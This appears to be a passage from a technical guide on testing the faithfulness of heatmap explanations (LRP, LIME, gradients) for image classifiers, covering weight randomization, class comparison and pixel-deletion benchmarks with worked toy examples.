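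The first repair, the smooth test, reduces noise by averaging each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. Gradient methods then scored worse, because much of their apparent sensitivity to randomization had been noise, while LRP-α1β0's score barely changed. Noise had therefore biased the comparison, but removing it this way narrowed the largest SSIM gap between methods by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

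The efficient test, the other repair, drops the comparison of pixels. It sorts a heatmap's values into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. A heatmap with most of its values in a few bins has low entropy, and one with evenly spread values has high entropy. The test score is the relative increase in entropy after all the weights become random. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful heatmap of a random network to look more disordered, so a higher score is better. Pure noise gains nothing from this test because its entropy is high from the start.

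No method won consistently across the four combinations of network and dataset. Guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient methods, while LRP-ε ranked slightly below random attributions in some settings. These rankings are weak evidence about faithfulness. The efficient test removes a bias toward noise, but it relies on a histogram, which ignores where the values are, and location is the main thing people want from a heatmap. Relevances of 4, 3 and −3 have the same entropy as −3, 4 and 3, so a heatmap could move its entire emphasis to another part of the image and score zero.

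Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test gives stable results when the image or weights change slightly and different results when they change drastically. A perfect test would score 1. The table averages the scores over four groups of attribution methods.

| Network and images | Original test | Smooth test | Efficient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
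| LeNet, clothing | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18, photographs | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The efficient version of the test helps on digits, but on photographs, where most people would use it, the three versions are practically equal. Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tried, including both LRP rules, responds to the weights to some degree and passes a yes-or-no test.

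The difficulty is deciding how much an explanation must change to pass the test. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) calls a method sensitive to a layer if randomizing that layer brings SSIM below 0.99, a threshold based on research into when people see two images as alike. A method is sensitive for an image only if this holds for every layer. The rule is clear and repeatable, but 0.99 is very lenient, because even a heatmap that kept nearly all of its structure would pass, as would noise.

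*Playing the Network Backward* compares the calculations behind the heatmaps instead of the heatmaps themselves. LRP works like many walkers that start at the class score and move down through the network, choosing each next neuron in proportion to its share of the relevance. The heatmap records only where the walkers end up, with a plus or minus sign. The paper measures the distance between two networks' routes, from 0 (identical) to 1 (none in common). This distance jumped as soon as the first layer was randomized and stayed near its value for a fully random network, even where the heatmaps still looked alike.

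So LRP does use the new weights, but information about them is lost when many paths through the network end at the same pixels. This helps explain the test result, but it doesn't make the heatmap more informative, because a person who sees only the heatmap can't tell which paths led to each pixel.

### Running the test now

The following procedure avoids most of these problems and requires no retraining.

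1. Choose at least 20 images, including some with two distinct objects. Pictures with one centered object make different networks look alike.
2. Randomize all layers at once, including biases and normalization values, and repeat this with about ten random draws. Check that accuracy falls to chance.
3. Explain the logit of the same class each time. Keep the LRP rules fixed. For LIME, keep the segmentation, the fill and the masks fixed.
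4. Keep the signs, and scale each heatmap by the square root of its mean squared value. Binder and colleagues recommend this over dividing by the maximum, which depends on a single pixel.
5. Report the rank correlation with and without signs, and show the spread over the draws. For LIME, correlate the coefficients.
6. Look at the heatmaps, since a repeated artifact can raise the scores.

The similarity scores need a reference. For LRP-0 and LRP-ε, a good reference is the image multiplied by random numbers, which shows how much similarity the input alone produces. For LRP-α1β0 and other rules that favor positive contributions, an edge map or the image's own brightness is better. If the original heatmap resembles the reference as closely as it resembles the heatmaps from the randomized networks, the image probably accounts for the similarity that remains after randomization. For LIME, explaining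 the trained network's prediction again with a second set of masks shows how much of the change is sampling noise.

If the heatmap stays similar when every layer is randomized, it isn't a reliable guide to what the network learned from images of this kind. Someone looking for a shortcut, such as the copyright tag in the horse photographs, should not use it, because it might highlight or miss the tag regardless of what the network had learned. The failure applies only to the rule and images tested, so another LRP composite must be tested separately. Similarity after randomizing only the top layers or a single layer is weaker evidence against the heatmap, since the remaining trained layers or skip connections may justify it.

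Passing this test shows that the weights affect the heatmap, but not that they affect it correctly. In the three-patch network, changing the top weights from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2 changes the LRP-α1β0 relevances for the input 111 from 1.33, 1.67 and 1 to 0.67, 2.33 and 2. The heatmap changes with the weights, yet the original heatmap shows patch 3 supporting a class that the patch counts against.

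## Testing whether the explanation changes with the class

The heatmap test that takes the least computation compares the heatmaps for two classes on the same image, such as "cat" and "dog" for a photograph that contains both. It doesn't require a second network or an altered picture. If the heatmaps are nearly identical, neither can show why the network gave one class a higher score than the other. LRP needs one extra backward pass to produce the second heatmap. LIME needs only a second regression, because the network has already scored every masked copy for every class.

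To try the test on the three-patch network, add a second class with the score 2h2. The image 111 scores 4 for both classes.

| Explanation of 111 (patches 1, 2, 3) | First class, 2h1 + h2 | Second class, 2h2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, 3, −3 | 0, 2, 2 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 1.33, 1.67, 1 | 0, 2, 2 |
| LIME, equal weights | 2.5, 2.5, −1.5 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Loss of score on removing one patch | 2, 3, −3 | 0, 2, 2 |

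All three methods pass. The network has only one hidden layer, however, and LRP-α1β0 fails this test in deep networks.

### Nearly identical heatmaps for a cat and a dog

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) used 200 validation images to run the test on three networks. Two of them, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The third, a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, was trained on the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

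For one photograph, the LRP-α1β0 heatmaps of VGG-16's logits for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same. With both heatmaps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371.

They then compared the heatmap for each image's correct class with the heatmap for a random class. SSIM was very close to 1 for a group of methods that included LRP-α1β0, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

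Randomizing the weights of VGG-16 from the top down split the methods into the same two groups. In the first group, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were randomized. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of an entire LRP-α1β0 heatmap, so Sixt and colleagues compared the original with both the new heatmap and its inverse, and kept the higher SSIM. That seems fair, since a reversed heatmap still has the same pattern. The methods fell into the same groups on ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the 2018 code of Adebayo and colleagues, which had made guided backpropagation look unchanged when the early layers were randomized.

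### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Passing relevance down through one layer multiplies it by a matrix. Each column lists the shares of one upper neuron's relevance that go to its inputs. Under LRP-α1β0, no share is negative, and the shares in a column add up to 1. The heatmap is the starting relevance at the output multiplied by each layer's matrix in turn.

Suppose a layer has two upper neurons, A and B. A gives its two inputs shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and B gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If several layers in a row divide relevance this way, it soon makes no difference whether the relevance started at A or at B:

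| Layers passed | Starting from A | Starting from B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 | 0.99999 |

Each layer mixes the two inputs and shrinks the gap between the columns to 30% of its previous size. After five layers, the product is almost a rank-1 matrix, one whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. Such a matrix turns any starting relevance into a multiple of that vector. The classes differ only in their last-layer weights, so choosing another class can change the strength and sign of the heatmap but not its pattern.

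Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices tends to a rank-1 matrix if the sequence of matrices converges. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Each further multiplication produces positive mixtures of these columns, and the mixtures stay inside the cone and lie closer together. The theorem excludes limits with an all-zero column or with two columns at right angles. Non-negative columns are at right angles when the corresponding neurons have no input in common.

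The theorem assumes infinitely many layers, but VGG-16 has only 16, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with VGG-16's layer sizes. The products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications their columns agreed to within rounding error. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because neurons at distant positions share no inputs. Relevance first loses its variety at each position, and this loss spreads across the image only as the convolution windows overlap.

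### Measuring the convergence

To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence:

1. Choose a layer and replace its relevance with a vector of random numbers, a.
2. Do the same with a second random vector, b.
3. Pass both down with the LRP rule being tested.
4. At each lower layer, compute the cosine similarity of the two results, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The similarity is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors pointing the same way. A high similarity far below the starting layer means that the starting relevance no longer matters. Sixt and colleagues used five random vectors for each of the 200 images. In convolutional layers, they computed the similarity separately at each position.

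Every method tested reached at least 0.99, except LRP-0, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, LRP-αβ with the unusually strong setting α = 5, β = 4. For LRP-α1β0, the median was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network, so the problem can occur without a very deep network. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, although it keeps some negative contributions.

### Which rules escape, and at what cost

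Negative shares can prevent convergence. For example, if the columns are (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), every second layer undoes the one before it, so after six layers, relevance that started at A is back at A. Real layers do not cancel exactly, but LRP-0 did not converge in any of the measurements.

However, LRP-0 heatmaps are noisy, since LRP-0 gives the same result as gradient times input. On VGG-16, LRP-α5β4 likewise converged less than settings with smaller α and β but gave noisier heatmaps. On ResNet-50, it still converged considerably. Sixt and colleagues did not report results for LRP-γ. It should lie between LRP-0 and LRP-α1β0, because a larger γ makes the negative shares smaller.

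DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP, passes down differences in activation between the image and a reference image, such as an all-zero or blurred one. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight can turn one into the other. Sixt and colleagues built a version without this exchange, and it converged as their theory predicts. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since removing the exchange alone produced the failure.

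A low SSIM between the explanations for two classes does not prove that a method distinguishes the classes well, because noise also lowers SSIM. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) judged by eye that guided backpropagation, LRP-α1β0 and LRP-0 used throughout VGG-16 each highlighted the same areas for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog".

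### Composites

Kohlbrenner and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, got better results with their recommended composite, which uses LRP-αβ only in the convolutional layers. Its heatmaps marked the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for the dog class.

They also measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box drawn around the object of the chosen class. Pictures in PASCAL VOC, one of their two image collections, often contain objects of several classes, while their ImageNet pictures have one labeled class each.

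| Share of positive relevance inside the box | Relevance spread evenly | LRP-α1β0 throughout | Composite with LRP-α1β0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, CaffeNet | 0.322 | 0.403 | 0.539 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.547 | 0.699 | 0.690 |

The composite is much better on PASCAL VOC but no better overall on ImageNet. This fits the diagnosis, because relevance can only land on the wrong class's object if the picture contains one. But the two rows come from different networks, so the images may not explain the whole difference. For objects covering at most a quarter of an ImageNet picture, the composite helped a little, raising the share from 0.306 to 0.347.

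Sixt and colleagues also tested composites. On VGG-16, the relevance stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to converge where LRP-αβ was first applied. As a result, the upper layers can only brighten or darken whole regions.

The composite did worse on ResNet-50, where it did not prevent global convergence. In the backward pass, the network's single fully connected layer is followed by an average-pooling layer that sends the same signal to all 49 positions of the last convolutional layer. On such a small grid, a few overlapping 3 × 3 windows are enough to mix the whole image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, reports that composites are more faithful in practice than any single rule. The ResNet-50 result is a reason to check that claim on the network being explained.

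### Subtracting the other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) noticed the problem two years before Sixt and colleagues, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They used positive-only rules on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet to explain the three most probable classes of each image and a random set of ten others, and the heatmaps were almost identical across classes.

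They blamed the pattern of active ReLUs and the positions chosen by max-pooling, which are the same for every class. This can't be the whole cause, because the gradient uses the same ReLUs and pooling positions and does not converge.

Their remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a second heatmap:

contrastive heatmap = max(0, R for the class − R for its opposite)

One version builds the opposite of the class by spreading the class's score evenly over all the other classes. The other does so by reversing the signs of the class's weights in the last layer. In pictures of zebras and elephants, both versions marked only the animal whose class was being explained.

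For the first class of the three-patch network, LRP-α1β0 assigns patches 1, 2 and 3 relevance of 1.33, 1.67 and 1. Starting from the second class with the same score of 4 gives 0, 2 and 2. The differences are 1.33, −0.33 and −1, and setting the negative ones to 0 gives a contrastive heatmap of 1.33, 0 and 0. Patch 3 no longer appears to support the first class, which is an improvement. But patch 2 also gets 0, even though it favors the first class, since removing it lowers the first class's score by 3 and the second's by only 2.

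Gu and colleagues also replaced a small square around each heatmap's highest point with average pixel values. On VGG-16, this lowered the output for the correct class by 0.371 with ordinary LRP and by 0.384 and 0.391 with the two contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation lowered it most, by 0.448, although it is insensitive to the class. In a picture with one main object, a method can find an important spot without taking the class into account. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still get similar contrastive heatmaps.

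Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not remove the convergence. In the five-layer example above, subtracting B's result from A's leaves 0.0024 and −0.0024, about half a percent of the original values. Even a remainder this small looks bright when the heatmap is scaled to its own maximum. The remainder can still be informative, as the zebra and elephant example suggests, but a caption should give its size relative to the original heatmaps.

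Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, criticize the equal penalty on all other classes. A class with no trace in the picture counts as much as the main competitor. They start instead from the gradient of the class's probability. If p_t is the probability of the class to explain and p_n that of another class, the starting relevances are

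p_t (1 − p_t) for the class, and −p_t p_n for each other class.

If three classes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the first starts with a relevance of 0.21 and the others with −0.175 and −0.035. Contrastive LRP would give the others −0.105 each. With two classes, the two methods differ only in scale.

In their best experiment, they computed heatmaps for VGG-16's second most probable class on 50,000 images. This class is often not the most prominent object in the picture. They then masked a patch around each heatmap's highest point. Masking the patch chosen by softmax-gradient LRP lowered the probability of that class most, at every patch size. Masking the patch chosen by ordinary LRP raised it, presumably because the patch lay on the object of the most probable class. Softmax-gradient LRP did poorly when the object filled the picture or was only a minor part of it. It also uses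 positive-only rules in the layers below the output, so the convergence should affect it as much as it affects contrastive LRP.

Both methods are narrower than ordinary LRP because they show only what favors this class over its rivals. In one example, softmax-gradient LRP removed almost all of the spider from the heatmap for "spider web". If the network recognizes webs partly by their spiders, the subtraction has removed real evidence. The heatmap before subtraction is therefore also worth checking for shortcuts.

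### How much similarity is legitimate

All classes use the same lower layers, so their heatmaps should have something in common. Binder and colleagues criticize randomization tests partly for this reason. They also computed an LRP heatmap for the summed activations of VGG-16's layer 12, without choosing a class. It resembled the heatmaps for particular classes, especially in the regions with little relevance.

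This explains why two classes may share their irrelevant regions, but not why their heatmaps would have an SSIM near 1 for a picture of a cat and a dog. In such a picture, the lower layers respond to both animals, and the upper layers determine which class each animal supports. Binder and colleagues object that a randomized network is unlike any network in use, but that objection doesn't apply here because both heatmaps come from the same trained network and the same unaltered image.

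Sixt and colleagues concede that a heatmap insensitive to the class may be good enough for some uses. Their example is detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local low-level features predict the disease and the scan contains no conflicting evidence. Such a heatmap can show where the network found strong features, but not which diagnosis they supported.

### Alignment with the input

Convergence explains why the class doesn't affect the pattern, but not why the pattern looks so much like the photograph. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer an explanation that covers both LRP-α1β0 and guided backpropagation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. The rank-1 theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLUs make the backward pass nonlinear.

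In a layer with random weights, the active neurons are those whose weight vectors point roughly toward the input. The others have negative sums, so the ReLU switches them off. The gradient adds up the active neurons' weight vectors, some with positive factors and some with negative ones, and these largely cancel. A rule that drops the negative terms adds only vectors that point roughly toward the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with enough neurons and weights that favor no direction, this sum approximates the input image.

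In a deeper network, each layer's result helps align the result for the layer below. The proof assumes that the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. This is nearly true of a random VGG-16 and less true of a trained one. In the experiments, the heatmap became more similar to the input as more layers used the filtering rules, and the similarity was greater in the random network. A trained network's heatmap loses the background because neurons in the upper layers do not respond to it.

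Zheng and colleagues argue that their account predicts more than convergence does. If the top layers could only rescale the heatmap, deleting most of their weights should affect it no more than randomizing them does. When the researchers kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in a fully connected layer and one row and one column of each convolutional filter, much of the heatmap disappeared, while random weights left it largely intact.

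The experiment rules out complete convergence across the whole image, but Sixt and colleagues had already described convergence in convolutional layers as partly local. If the upper layers set the brightness of each region, deleting their weights can black out regions that random weights would only brighten or dim.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues supports convergence. They started the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest 10% of its positive activations. When the starting layer was high in VGG-16, both gave the same heatmap. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence against Binder and colleagues' view that large activations dominate the result. This is also expected if the starting relevance hardly matters. The convergence and alignment accounts are compatible, because convergence removes the influence of the class and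 alignment makes what is left resemble the photograph.

### Why LIME does not fail this way

LIME propagates nothing back through the network's layers, so it has no chain of matrices that could converge. It fits a surrogate model directly to each class's scores. If both classes use the same masks, mask weights and penalty, and the surrogates keep every superpixel, subtracting one class's coefficients from the other's gives exactly the LIME explanation of the difference between their scores. The two classes can have the same coefficients only if no superpixel affects this difference in the surrogate.

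LIME can mistakenly give two classes the same explanation because its surrogate is linear. Suppose one class scores 1 point higher than another when patches 1 and 2 are both present or both gray, and 1 point lower otherwise. If all masks are weighted equally, the surrogate's coefficients for the difference are all zero, so LIME gives both classes the same explanation. Adding layers to the network does not in itself make this more likely.

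Probabilities cause two other problems, which logits avoid. In a two-class network, the probabilities add up to 1, so the coefficients for one class are those for the other with the signs reversed, and heatmaps of their absolute values are identical. With 1,000 classes, an unlikely class has a probability near zero on almost every copy, so its coefficients are close to zero too.

### Choosing the classes and reading the result

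The best images for this test contain two clearly different objects that the network recognizes. For LRP, both logits should be positive, because a negative logit reverses the sign of the whole LRP-α1β0 heatmap. Dividing each heatmap by its total relevance removes the difference in scale between them, if the total is not close to zero.

*CASE* (2025) compares the heatmaps for each image's two most probable classes and counts how many of the most relevant pixels they share. A method passes if a statistical test shows that the median overlap is below 50%. This threshold is lenient, because two random heatmaps that each mark 5% of the pixels would share only about 5% of them. The test can also be unfair to faithful methods, because the top two classes are often similar. A network may recognize two breeds of dog by the same fur and ears, and faithful heatmaps for the two would then overlap heavily.

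That justification does not apply when the heatmaps for a zebra and an elephant standing side by side overlap heavily. If removing the zebra lowers the zebra logit but does not change the elephant logit, the two heatmaps should differ over the zebra.

A heatmap that passes this test may still be wrong about the details. If an LRP composite marks the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog", that is some evidence of which animal supported which class. But the bright outline of the cat's ears could still come from the fixed pattern in the lower layers, so finding out whether the network used the ears requires altering them in the image.

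## Testing by removing the highlighted pixels

If a heatmap marks the pixels that a network relied on, removing them should lower the class score faster than removing other pixels. The deletion test measures how fast the score falls. It checks whether the marked pixels affect the score, whereas randomization and class comparisons show only that the heatmap depends on the network and the class. The test is popular and easy to run, but small changes in its design can reverse the result.

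### From a heatmap to a curve

1. Divide the image into regions, which can be single pixels, small squares or superpixels.
2. Rank the regions from the highest attribution to the lowest.
3. Replace the top region with a fill value and record the class score.
4. Replace the next region as well, and continue until a set share of the image is gone.
5. Summarize the resulting curve by its area.
6. Repeat with the regions in random order, for comparison.

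Bach and colleagues' 2015 version, called pixel flipping, worked on black-and-white images, where each pixel has only one other value to take. Samek and colleagues extended it to color photographs the same year and named it region perturbation. They summarize the curve by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed over k = 0 to L and averaged over the images

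Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, and L is the total number of removals. A large AOPC means the score falls quickly. Other papers, including *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), report the area under the curve, where a small value is better. For the same image and steps, AOPC is the original score minus the average height of the curve.

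The test can also run in the opposite order, removing the least relevant regions first. With a good heatmap, the score should then stay high for as long as possible. An insertion test starts from a fully replaced image and adds regions back, most relevant first, so the score should rise quickly. With the same fill, insertion produces the same images as removing the least relevant regions first, in reverse order. The two tests differ only if their fills differ, for example when insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image.

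### Deletion and insertion disagree about three patches

For the image 111, LRP-0 gives the patches relevances of 4, 3 and −3, and LRP-α1β0 gives them 1.33, 1.67 and 1. Both rank patch 3 last, but LRP-0 ranks patch 1 first and LRP-α1β0 ranks patch 2 first.

| Gray fill | LRP-0 | LRP-α1β0 | Average of all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of patches | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | – |
| Scores during deletion | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 4, 1, 1, 0 | – |
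| Area over the deletion curve | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Scores during insertion | 0, 4, 7, 4 | 0, 3, 7, 4 | – |
| Average height during insertion | 3.75 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

LRP-α1β0 scores better on deletion and LRP-0 scores better on insertion. LRP-α1β0 does well on deletion even though it gives patch 3 the wrong sign, because the test uses only the order of the patches. LIME with its package's default kernel also ranks the patches 2, 1, 3, so it gets the same curves as LRP-α1β0 even though it gives patch 3 a strongly negative coefficient.

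The last step of the insertion curve adds patch 3 and lowers the score from 7 to 4, although LRP-α1β0 gives that patch a positive value. A tester can detect this mismatch by comparing the direction of each step with the sign of the attribution, but not from the area under the curve alone.

The two tests disagree because the patches interact. With patch 3 present, removing patch 2 lowers the score by 3 points and removing patch 1 lowers it by 2. With patch 3 gone, removing patch 1 lowers the score by 4 points and removing patch 2 lowers it by 3. Deletion compares patches 1 and 2 while patch 3 is present, and insertion compares them while it is absent. Of the six possible orders, 2, 1, 3 is the best for deletion and 1, 2, 3 is the best for insertion, so no single heatmap can get the best result on both tests.

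### The first large comparison

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with two older methods on 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet and two sets of scene photographs, SUN397 and MIT Places. The older methods were the size of the gradient and deconvolution, which sends the score backward through the network's filters and discards negative signals at each ReLU.

The test divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the 100 most relevant according to the heatmap, one after another, with random colors. This changed 15.7% of the image. The colors were random because a region should count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. The test repeated the replacement ten times to average out the randomness.

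LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, with LRP-ε slightly ahead of LRP-α2β1. Deconvolution came second. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradient was unreliable because the network had been trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 images already differed somewhat from its training images.

This was good early evidence that LRP locates important regions better than the size of the gradient does. But the comparison was a weak test, because the gradient measures how the score responds to changes in the pixels, and the comparison did not include gradient times input, any removal method, or LIME, which did not exist yet.

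In another experiment, AOPC rose with accuracy as a small network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. AOPC therefore depends on the network as well as the heatmap, so a difference in AOPC between two networks is weak evidence about which one has the better explanations.

A later review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), repeated the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, filling the removed pixels by inpainting to avoid obvious artifacts. Integrated gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the curve then leveled off. The review links the early drop to adversarial examples, which are small changes that fool a network while leaving the object in place. It notes that LRP and occlusion did not produce them. Because a steep early drop can come from pixels whose removal confuses the network, whether integrated gradients or LRP looks better may depend on how many pixels the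 tester removes.

### The objection that masked images are unfamiliar

A network's score for a photograph full of gray holes may fall because the holes removed evidence or because the network was trained on whole photographs and has never seen anything like them. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that both effects contribute to the drop, and calls assuming otherwise one of the test's most fatal flaws.

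In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), a ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% once a random 90% of the pixels were replaced by the mean color. A new network trained on pictures with 90% of their pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

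This is a serious problem when using a falling curve as evidence that the removed pixels were important. It is less serious when comparing two heatmaps, as long as the holes do the same damage for both. Often they don't, because a heatmap with scattered bright pixels produces hundreds of tiny holes, while a LIME heatmap produces a few large ones.

### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a retraining test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean color, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The faster the new networks' accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the attribution method.

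"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 methods on three image collections, training five networks for each setting, or 1,350 in total. The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. Averaging the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, or taking the variance of the gradients over those copies, did far better. The study did not include LRP or LIME.

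To show that retraining is necessary, they built a data set with 16 features, only 4 of which carry information about the class. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall almost at once, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, it stayed level until all 12 had been removed.

The example supports a different conclusion if the goal is to explain a particular model. All 16 features share a noise term, and a linear model fitted to these data uses the 12 uninformative features to cancel the noise in the other 4, so removing the 12 makes its predictions worse. Deletion without retraining correctly shows that this model uses them, even though ROAR also correctly shows that they carry no information about the class.

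That distinction matters for finding shortcuts. Suppose a faithful heatmap marks the copyright tag in the horse photographs. ROAR removes the tag from every picture and trains a new network, which can learn to recognize the animal instead. Accuracy hardly drops, so the faithful heatmap gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different network from the one explained and that redundant inputs can keep accuracy from dropping. These limitations make ROAR unsuitable for judging a heatmap of one existing network. ROAR also scores a method over a whole data set, so it can't evaluate a single explanation.

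### Information in the shape of the holes

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem with retraining, which is that the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and the heatmap marks the object, the removed pixels will be on the object's side. A retrained network can infer the answer from where pixels are missing, so accuracy stays high and a correct heatmap scores poorly.

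They separate the effects with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the last term offsets it if the mask is hard to see in the image. When the removed pixels are all filled with the same color, the mask is easy to see, so the last term is close to zero and barely offsets the information leaked by the mask.

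The leak was large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a network given the masks without the images classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), hides the holes by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors. The four direct neighbors get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbors are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together, then adds a little noise. Rong and colleagues used rank correlation to check how well different versions of the test agreed about eight methods:

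| Versions compared | Fixed color | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed color, removing the most important pixels first ranked the methods in an order unrelated to the one from removing the least important first. With the new fill, retraining hardly changed the ranking, so ROAD omits it, which reduced the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The eight methods were integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three averaged variants of each, so these results do not cover LRP or LIME either.

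Greater agreement between the two directions makes a test more convenient but doesn't prove that the test is correct. In the three-patch network, the directions disagree because the patches interact, and a fill that made them agree would hide that interaction. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

The fill also introduces a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD both favor blurry heatmaps. For ROAD, a likely reason is that neighboring pixels are similar, so averaging the neighbors nearly restores a single missing pixel. Removing scattered pixels therefore removes much less information than removing a solid block. This would help LIME, whose attributions are constant within each superpixel, and hurt LRP heatmaps made of fine dots and lines.

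### Fine-tuning on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (2024) briefly fine-tunes the network on randomly masked inputs, rather than leaving it unchanged or retraining it, so that it gets used to missing pixels. The masks do not depend on any heatmap, so the network cannot learn the class from their shape. The test then limits how much it removes at once, to keep the masked inputs similar to those used in fine-tuning.

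The evaluation of F-Fidelity is better designed than most. It adds increasing amounts of random noise to one explanation method's output, so the correct ranking of the degraded versions is known in advance. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than existing tests did. This shows that it can detect added noise, but not that it can choose fairly between an LRP heatmap and a LIME heatmap, which differ in much more than their amount of noise.

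Fine-tuning also changes the network, although much less than retraining does. A careful tester would compute new heatmaps for the fine-tuned network and check that they match the original network's. If they don't match, the test evaluates a different network from the one in use.

### Choosing the fill and the direction together

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, keep the network unchanged and study how the fill affects the ranking. Their opening example compares LRP, integrated gradients and the plain gradient under two fills. One pastes in content from a random training image, and the other uses a diffusion model to generate content that fits the rest of the image.

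| Fill | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | most relevant | integrated gradients | LRP | gradient |
| Training image | least relevant | LRP | gradient | integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | most relevant | LRP | gradient | integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | least relevant | integrated gradients | LRP | gradient |

Integrated gradients is always either first or last. Anyone introducing a new method could pick the row that suits it.

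The same kind of reversal occurs in the three-patch network if a removed patch keeps half its brightness instead of turning gray. Deleting patches in LRP-0's order then gives scores of 4, 2, 1.5 and 2, and deleting them in LRP-α1β0's order gives 4, 2.5, 1.5 and 2. The areas over the curves are 1.625 for LRP-0 and 1.5 for LRP-α1β0, so LRP-0 now does better on the deletion test, although the network and the heatmaps are unchanged.

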